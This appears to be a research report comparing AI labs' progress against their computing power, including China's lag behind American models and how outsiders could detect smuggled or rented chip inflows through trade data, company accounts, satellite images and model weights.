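Grok 3 came out five and a half months after the cluster reached 100,000 chips. (Epoch AI's index dates the release to April, when developers got access, which would make the gap 3.7 months.) Epoch estimates that training took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, 100,000 chips would need about 100 days for that, so xAI must have started the main run soon after the cluster was ready.

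Between December 2024 and July 2025, xAI made about ten months' worth of frontier progress in seven months. This small capability jump came after a sudden gain in computing power, with about the delay one would expect.

The chips improved xAI's results surprisingly little, however. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 scored 137.1, only two points below Grok 3, with about a hundredth of the training compute. By the formula in the previous section, a hundredfold compute advantage should equal 14 to 22 months of progress, but two points equal only two to four months. Either Epoch's estimate of Grok 3's training compute is much too high or xAI's methods were far less efficient than DeepSeek's. If the methods explain the small gap, xAI's results are a poor guide to what DeepSeek would do with 100,000 chips and probably understate it.

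xAI's position didn't last either. It opened a second site, which Epoch put at about 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, yet Grok 4.5 trailed the frontier by almost seven months that July. Epoch now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 and as one of three users of the second site. Some of the computing power that xAI assembled so quickly therefore serves a competitor with better models.

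xAI could also buy any chip it wanted, and it could hire from the leading American labs. A Chinese lab with new chips would start with better-tested methods than xAI had in 2024, but it would have fewer ways to fill the gaps in them.

### Meta's abundant chips

Meta was one of Nvidia's largest customers when its models fell behind. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, trailed the best model by about a month.

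| Model | Released | Score | Months behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 6.8 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 3.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 5.9 |

Meta didn't use much computing power on Llama 4's final training run, so the model's performance doesn't prove that computing power matters less than people think. Epoch estimates that training Llama 4 Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of what DeepSeek used for V3, and the two models scored almost the same. Meta had also not yet released a reasoning model, while OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had. That explains only part of the gap with the leading models, because Maverick was about five and a half months behind even the best non-reasoning models.

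Meta then recovered some ground. It made about 15 months of frontier progress in the 12 months between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, the first model in its new series. Its Prometheus data centre grew from 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 410,000 in January 2026, but Muse Spark came out less than three months later, which is too soon for most of those chips to have made a difference. Meta had also hired many researchers from rival labs in 2025, and that is at least as good an explanation for the recovery as the added computing power.

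Meta's Prometheus was the largest AI data centre in the world for parts of early 2026. That August, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.2 was still five to six months behind the frontier. It scored about two points lower than Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, although the margins of error overlap.

Meta's latest model, Muse Wonder, ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in user votes but scored lower on fixed tests. In late November, it was fourth overall on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, three places above Fable 5.2, according to ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). On the fixed tests of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, Muse Wonder's standard version scored 44 and Fable 5.2 scored 65.

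Meta's experience shows that a company can own more than enough chips and still train a model that is too small or miss a change of method. Labs in a restricted state could make the same mistakes after regaining access. Chinese labs have made neither recently, so they may be less likely than Meta was to waste a delivery of chips.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states are the only restricted states apart from China with a real prospect of getting very large numbers of chips, but they have far fewer AI researchers than China. Their best-known models are the Falcon series from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Falcon-180B scored 111.7 in September 2023, about 14 points below GPT-4, which was then six months old. Falcon 2, a much smaller model from May 2024, scored 109.1.

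Epoch's index runs to August 2026 and includes no later model from the Gulf. Developers there may have trained some that Epoch never scored, but there is no sign of a jump after the 2025 approvals.

There has hardly been time for a capability jump. The largest project, Stargate UAE, belongs to the Emirati company G42, and Epoch expected it to have its first 250,000 H100-equivalents only in December 2026. Epoch projects two million by the start of 2028, as many as China had inside its borders at the end of 2025. But the listed user is OpenAI, so the chips in the Emirates will improve an American company's models.

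G42 has some computing power for its own use in an American data centre it shares with Anthropic. Epoch put the data centre's capacity at 20,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, so a lack of chips doesn't fully explain why G42 has no frontier model. A state without experienced labs may do better renting out computing power than developing models, at least at first. This has little bearing on China but is more relevant to what a state such as Vietnam could do with a sudden supply of computing power.

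### China's gap during the smuggling surge

Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. These figures cover every day, including the long waits between releases. Epoch has since revised its scores, which puts some Chinese models closer to the frontier on the day they came out.

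| Model | Released | Score | Months behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 |

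Gaps from before 2025 are too sensitive to small differences in score to include. The leading models of mid-2024 had such similar scores that Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released that September, comes out a week behind the frontier, but a score a tenth of a point lower would have put it three months behind.

China's smuggled computing power roughly tripled in 2025, but its best models still fell further behind the frontier. They made less than eight months of frontier progress in the 12 months after DeepSeek released R1. R1 owed its position to DeepSeek's speed rather than its chips. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that DeepSeek switched to reasoning models extremely quickly, before many American companies did.

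Developers need at least four months to produce a model with new chips, though, so most of the effect of the smuggled ones should have appeared in 2026. The gap narrowed that year by 1.3 months between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3. Smuggled chips made up nearly a quarter of China's stock at the end of 2025, so they had enlarged it by about a third. With a *g* of 12, the formula gives 1.3 months for an increase of that size.

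The close match means very little, because K3's 90% range runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and that uncertainty alone could put its gap anywhere from 2.8 to 5.3 months. A surge of this size would not be visible in the national gap. Even so, the gap might have widened further without those chips.

British estimates, by contrast, suggest that the gap narrowed. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed by six to ten months at the start of 2025 and by four to seven months in a later analysis. That period includes the smuggling surge, but two estimates can't show when the narrowing began. Epoch's scores put R1, also an open model, a month behind, so the two sources disagree by at least five months about the gap at the start of 2025.

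Epoch estimates that Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei doubled from 66,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents around New Year 2026. Alibaba's models were 6.3 months behind in February and 4.9 months behind in August. Leading labs double the computing power used in their training runs about every five months, so even if Zhangbei were Alibaba's only site, the expansion would only have kept the company from falling further behind. Something else probably explains why the gap narrowed.

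### Kimi K3 and the latest gap

Kimi K3 looked like a jump to many people who follow the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk had suggested early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at front-end coding and ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

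A week after K3's release, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that China's AI gap with the US had already fallen to a record low of 6% in June, from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) links the change to GLM-5.2's first place in a coding ranking. CAISI judged that model to be about six months behind.

K3's results depend even more on the test. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12. But The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

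Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control of the program through about 20 of the flaws, while K3 did not manage this with any of them.

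Lambert thought K3 had narrowed the gap to three to five months, from a debated six to nine. If both ranges were right, that would be a clear jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, replied in effect that nothing unusual had happened, because K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the Chinese trend line. The revised scores support Mowshowitz. China made 6.9 months of progress in the 5.6 months from Kimi K2.5 to K3. The gap was 7.1 months the day before K3's release, when Qwen3.7-Max was China's best model, so comparing that day with the next makes China appear to have gained almost three months overnight.

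K3 is also a useful test of the formula for turning computing power into months, because Moonshot was already an experienced lab and gained much more computing power between two models. K3 took about eight times as much training compute as K2, if Cunningham's estimate is right, and Moonshot says its methods were 2.5 times as efficient, so effective compute rose about 20-fold. At a *g* of 12, the formula converts that to 14.5 months of frontier progress. Moonshot went from 6.8 months behind the frontier to 4.4 in a year, which means it made about 14.5 months of progress in 12.

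Some of that agreement is luck, since a *g* of 50 gives only nine months and K2, unlike K3, was not a reasoning model at release. Still, the formula was far more accurate here than for xAI. Lambert attributes K3 to scaling known ingredients such as data, algorithms and architecture. For a lab that already has these ingredients, more chips seem to yield roughly the gain the formula predicts.

American labs have pulled ahead again since July. In November, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about 17 points above K3, which had been five points behind the leader when it came out. The gap was nine months in early December, or less if a newer Chinese model has beaten K3's score. Nine months makes the gap look small, because gaining 17 points would take more than 14 months at the usual 14 points a year, though the leading models have recently improved faster than that.

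Other measures also point to a wider gap. ITHome reports that no Chinese model was in Arena's overall top 20 for the week to 22 November. K3 ranked 22nd and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 29th. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says K3.1 Pro reached the level of one American closed model within 93 days, but trails the best ones by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. Nvidia's H200 deliveries can't have affected these results yet, because the first models trained on those chips are only now due.

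### Losing rented chips

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese companies had used such data centres to train models on Nvidia chips without importing them. ChinaTalk estimates that they rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than a third of the computing power available to them.

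News reports soon suggested that the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot might be delayed. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas access.

That forecast is plausible. Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K3 about six months apart. For the same work to take twice as long, Moonshot would have to lose about half of its computing power, somewhat more than the average Chinese company would lose. A startup without large data centres of its own may well rent that much of its computing power. Moonshot also planned to list its shares in Hong Kong, which gave it a reason to play down the risk, although people who want the rule withdrawn have a reason to exaggerate it.

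The effect on China's gap would be smaller. If Moonshot were China's only leading lab and each new model came out 4.4 months behind, the average gap would be 4.4 months plus half the time between releases. Doubling that time from six months to 12 would raise the average from 7.4 months to 10.4. Alibaba, DeepSeek and others would shorten the wait by releasing their own models in between. If the loss of every rented chip were spread evenly over all Chinese labs, it would set them back by one and a half to two months of frontier progress, plus whatever they would have gained by renting more.

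Measures against distillation came the same autumn. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and labs have tried to block the practice. Any delay in 2027 could come from either cause or from the halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments.

A lab that loses chips has to train a smaller model or take longer. If it instead loses access to Claude's outputs, it can still do its main training run on schedule, but the model may be weaker at coding and agent tasks, where distilled data helps most. The reported doubling of Moonshot's release times therefore seems more consistent with a chip shortage. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a lab can replace distilled data by generating its own, which also takes chips and time.

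Comparing companies would be more reliable. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax took far more of Claude's outputs than DeepSeek did. If MiniMax falls behind while DeepSeek keeps pace, and both have lost a similar share of their chips, less distillation is the more likely cause. If labs that relied on foreign data centres fall behind but Alibaba, which has its own large site in Zhangbei, does not, the rule is probably the cause. The rule is less than three weeks old, and even at the fastest pace from cluster to release, a model trained entirely under it would not come out before about March 2027.

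## How outsiders could detect a sudden inflow of chips

A model trained on new chips comes out at least four months after the chips arrive. Anyone who wants an earlier warning has to look for signs of the chips in customs records, company accounts and satellite images. None of these sources gives a direct count of AI chips, and what looks like an inflow in any of them could have an ordinary explanation.

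### Two records of the same trade

When a server crosses a border, the exporting country records a sale and the importing country records a purchase. Analysts compare the two:

*gap = imports the buyer's country records − exports the seller's country records*

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 85,000 to 130,000 chips at $25,000 to $38,000 each, roughly a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in those years.

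Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese records because Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so the smuggler mainly has to deceive officials in the exporting country. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers whose papers called them electric components. If such a shipment got through and the Chinese importer declared it correctly, Malaysia would record components and China would record servers. Comparing the two countries' records works less well when Beijing also restricts imports, as it has with the H20 and H200, because smugglers then have a reason to lie at both ends.

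The two records can also differ without anyone lying. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but these differences are far too small to explain $3.2 billion. The treatment of third countries matters more. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that China records where a product was made, while the exporter records where it is sending it. China therefore reports server imports from Taiwan 75 times as large as the exports to China that Taiwan reports.

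The same rule could account for part of the Malaysian gap. If a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it on to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Malaysia makes plenty of servers. TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled them in Johor since 2023 and that Supermicro's new plant there can ship up to 5,000 racks a month. Similarly, American makers of chip manufacturing equipment earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, far more than customs data implied, and an analyst quoted by KrASIA points to their factories in Malaysia and Singapore.

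The price per unit helps separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of China's server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and got $350,000 to $450,000, more than the average for servers shipped to the United States. The average for China's imports rose sharply in 2026. An eight-chip AI server costs about that much, while an ordinary server costs far less. A high unit price is good evidence of AI servers but not proof, because an importer could declare a full rack of ordinary servers as one unit and reach the same price. Nanos and colleagues estimate that public statistics show at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, much of it direct imports into China. They call these statistics "infallible", but they also say that mismatches are normal, and SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data.

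Trade data arrive quickly. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported April's imports by 12 May 2025, using Taiwanese government figures. Malaysia had imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors in four months, more than in all of 2024. Interpreting such a surge takes much longer, and Juniewicz did not publish her comparison until September 2026.

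The 2025 surge also had several plausible causes. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March, up 366% on a year earlier. The publication raised the possibility of smuggling, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and companies were buying ahead of an American rule that would have limited sales. The size of the surge is uncertain because TrendForce gave a figure of $2.40 billion for the same month, citing the same Taiwanese agency as Tom's Hardware. One of them may have used revised figures or a different category of goods. Malaysia's own monthly figures are preliminary, according to Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025).

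No customs code covers AI chips alone. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in, which also includes chips for phones and cars. World imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023, so a few billion dollars' worth of AI chips would be hard to detect. Servers are a better category, with world imports of $35 billion under the code OEC uses.

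Epoch AI has tried to map where the world's AI chips end up. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, introduced in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production, because Huawei's chips don't cross a border before they reach a Chinese data centre. The main result, given in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares cover several years of deliveries, so a few months of unusual imports would hardly change them. An analyst looking for a sudden inflow would do better with the monthly records.

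Trade data also exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips never pass through Chinese customs. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Following individual shipments

Investigators sometimes trace individual shipments, which gives better proof but covers much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese records. C4ADS also found buyers in Chinese procurement records, but sellers had often bundled the chips into larger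 contracts.

A serial number can sometimes connect a server to its original buyer. A server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, and its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Outsiders can infer from one such server that a route exists, but not how many other servers took it.

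Sellers' catalogues are nearly the only public evidence of chips reaching Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia. Catalogues only show what dealers offer, and the dealers may have sold very few chips.

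Court cases come too late to give warning. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro employees diverted chips in 2024 and 2025, but the arrests came only in March 2026. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused set up dummy equipment to pass audits, so even inspectors who visit a site can fail to notice that the chips are gone.

Chips that transmit their location could make it possible to detect a sudden inflow much faster. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says that American policymakers increasingly see such tracking as a good way to detect smuggling. Outsiders would benefit only if regulators or manufacturers published the results.

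### Company accounts

Nvidia's quarterly revenue reports, usually published within a month of the quarter's end, are the best public source on legal sales. The $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026 is the main evidence that H200 exports had begun in earnest. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) converts such revenue into chip numbers using average prices and what companies tell investors. A wrong price can easily throw off the result by a third. Epoch AI notes that chips may take time to go into service after delivery.

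Nvidia's accounts also include smuggled chips, but list them under another country. Nvidia reports revenue by billing location and doesn't have to disclose where the chips go, as TrendForce points out. If Nvidia sold a chip to a company in Singapore that later sent it to China, the accounts would still show a sale to Singapore. Between February and April 2025, Malaysia imported graphics processors worth $5.33 billion, equal to about an eighth of Nvidia's expected revenue for the quarter.

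Server makers report sooner, because companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month. SemiAnalysis' *Sample Chipbook* (2026) used these figures, along with Taiwan's server production and memory imports, to identify strong data-centre growth in July and August 2025. But monthly revenue figures rarely show who bought the servers, and a manufacturer that sells to American cloud companies may have a record month without sending anything to China.

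A very large purchase can show up in the buyer's accounts. Alibaba and Tencent publish their capital spending each quarter, but ByteDance is privately owned and does not. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, which averages $4.4 billion a quarter. If it bought 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the $270 million bill would be about 6% of one quarter's spending, and an outsider couldn't distinguish it from spending on a new building or Huawei chips. A purchase of 100,000 would be much easier to see, although the company might spread the payment over several quarters.

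Capital spending is also a poor guide to how many chips a company rents, because an AI lab could rent a large cluster without any change in its own capital spending. Epoch AI, which estimates who owns AI chips from company disclosures and outside analysts' figures, warns that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Data centres are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity their chips use turns into heat, which large cooling units on the roof or beside the building have to remove. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of this equipment to estimate the number of chips at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

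The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small units, and another had none that Cottier and Bye could see. They ruled out that zone because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so would need more cooling. They estimated room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment in the other zones, based on the type, size and number of cooling units on four finished buildings there.

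The next step is to work out how much of that capacity is in use:

*chips in use = power capacity of working buildings × share of racks filled ÷ power per chip*

About 76% of the racks in the Horinger area reportedly hold equipment, which lowers the 286 megawatts to about 217. Three of the four buildings were working by August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that they use 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye conclude that the three buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server. Together, the chips can do arithmetic about as fast as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

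The images can also show whether a building is in operation. Signs include water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans, which appear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. On 5 March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. On 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Chips could have started running there at any time in the ten weeks between the images. Epoch AI published its analysis in early November, almost three months after the 18 August image showing the third building in operation.

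For a new site, satellites can give much earlier warning than any other source. Epoch AI expects the only building under construction at Horinger in August 2026 to start operating in February 2028, because earlier buildings started operating about two years after work on their shells began. But an empty building shows only that its owner expects to get chips, and imported chips could go into a hall that is already finished.

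Cooling equipment doesn't show what kind of chip it cools. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix at Horinger from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. If the site used H200s instead, at about 1.5 kilowatts each, the same 170 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 113,000 H100s, 40% more than the inferred mix. If Huawei replaced its chips with smuggled Nvidia ones, the buildings might look the same from above.

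Outsiders also have trouble detecting China's many smaller data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only systems that researchers have verified. When researchers find an old site they had missed, the recorded total rises even though no new chips have arrived.

### What a released model gives away

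A new model can be evidence of new chips, because outsiders can estimate how much computing went into it. They use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, two for making a prediction and four for working out how to correct it:

*training compute ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 150 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take

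*6 × 150 billion × 40 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

Getting from there to the number of chips requires two more guesses:

*chips = training compute ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × running time)*

An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 30% utilisation, about 15,000 of them could finish this run in 90 days. At 40% utilisation over 180 days, 6,000 would be enough, but at 20% utilisation over 60 days, the lab would need 35,000. The same model could therefore come from a lab's old cluster or from one several times as large.

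For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* should count only the parameters the model uses for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its training compute 27-fold. Anyone who downloads an open model can find this number. The amount of training text is harder to find because it isn't recorded in the weights. Cunningham had to assume 35 trillion tokens for K3. With 20 trillion, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with 50 trillion, 3.1 × 10²⁵. For closed models, such as Alibaba's best, outsiders usually know neither number.

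The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes another six. If a lab generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts with the model above and trained on all of them, it would use another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the main run. Labs seldom publish how many attempts they generated.

Test scores are an even weaker guide to computing power. Distillation or a better method can raise a model's scores without any new chips. A lab can also train its models abroad. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and bring them home. The best Chinese model could improve this way even if China imported no chips. Outsiders who relied on scores would also miss a large delivery of chips that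 a lab used only to serve customers.

The weights of open models may reveal what type of chip a developer used more reliably than how many. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which software generates differently on different hardware, and traces of them remain in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched for the settings that best reproduced these traces. It matched six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 to Blackwell chips, and earlier models from the same companies to Nvidia's older Hopper generation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, it repeated the test on actual Blackwell chips.

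This is good evidence that these labs had access to Blackwells, but it came four months after K3's release. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) points out that it doesn't show where the training took place, who owned the chips or whether anyone broke the law. A lab could also initialize the weights on one chip and train on thousands of another kind. The method probably couldn't detect an inflow of H200s, because they have the same processor as the H100.

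### An inflow of 300,000 chips

Suppose Chinese companies obtained 300,000 H200s between January and March 2027, after Taiwanese factories assembled them into 37,500 eight-chip servers and smugglers sent the servers through Malaysia. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost $8.1 billion. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would need 450 megawatts, more than two and a half times what Horinger uses now.

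| Source | Likely first sign | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's trade records | Mid-February 2027 | About $2.7 billion a month in extra exports to Malaysia |
| China's trade records | Late March | Thousands of expensive servers made in Taiwan |
| Nvidia's accounts | Late February to late May | Higher revenue, but under other countries' names |
| Alibaba's and Tencent's accounts | May | Higher capital spending, if either was a large buyer |
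| Satellite images | May to July, plus time for analysis | More cooling equipment in use |
| Released models | May 2027 to May 2028 | One or more larger training runs |

Taiwan's export data would probably give the first sign. The extra $2.7 billion a month would about equal Malaysia's record imports of graphics processors in April 2025. Chinese customs data would give better evidence about six weeks later, since China usually publishes January and February together. Chip prices inside China might fall even sooner, because 300,000 smuggled chips would make each one easier to buy, but weaker demand could also lower prices.

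The most likely false alarm would be new data centres in Malaysia, which would raise Taiwan's exports as much as an inflow to China of the same size. Buyers rushing to order before a new American rule might also raise exports. Outsiders could check for a real inflow by seeing whether Chinese imports of expensive servers rise as well. Legal chips are easy to count before they reach the mainland. The reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are twice this hypothetical inflow, but few had reached the mainland by early November. A new Huawei data centre seen in satellite images could also cause a false alarm, as could a strong model built with distillation.

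Corrections to the data can be larger than the inflow. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, from its estimates of who owns AI chips, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. That correction removed more than three times as many chips as the inflow in this example would add, so an outsider comparing the totals before and after would have seen a decrease.

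According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. This creates an unusually good opportunity to test the trade data. If these countries were a main route for smuggling, China's recorded imports of expensive servers from the region should fall sharply in early 2027. If imports don't fall, the servers either came from existing stocks or were not the AI servers they seemed to be.

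Even if outsiders correctly counted 300,000 chips, they couldn't tell how large any capability jump would be, because that depends on how many of the chips one lab controls. Trade records can't show this, because the importer is often a dealer. Satellite images could show one very large new site, but its owner might rent it out to a dozen companies.
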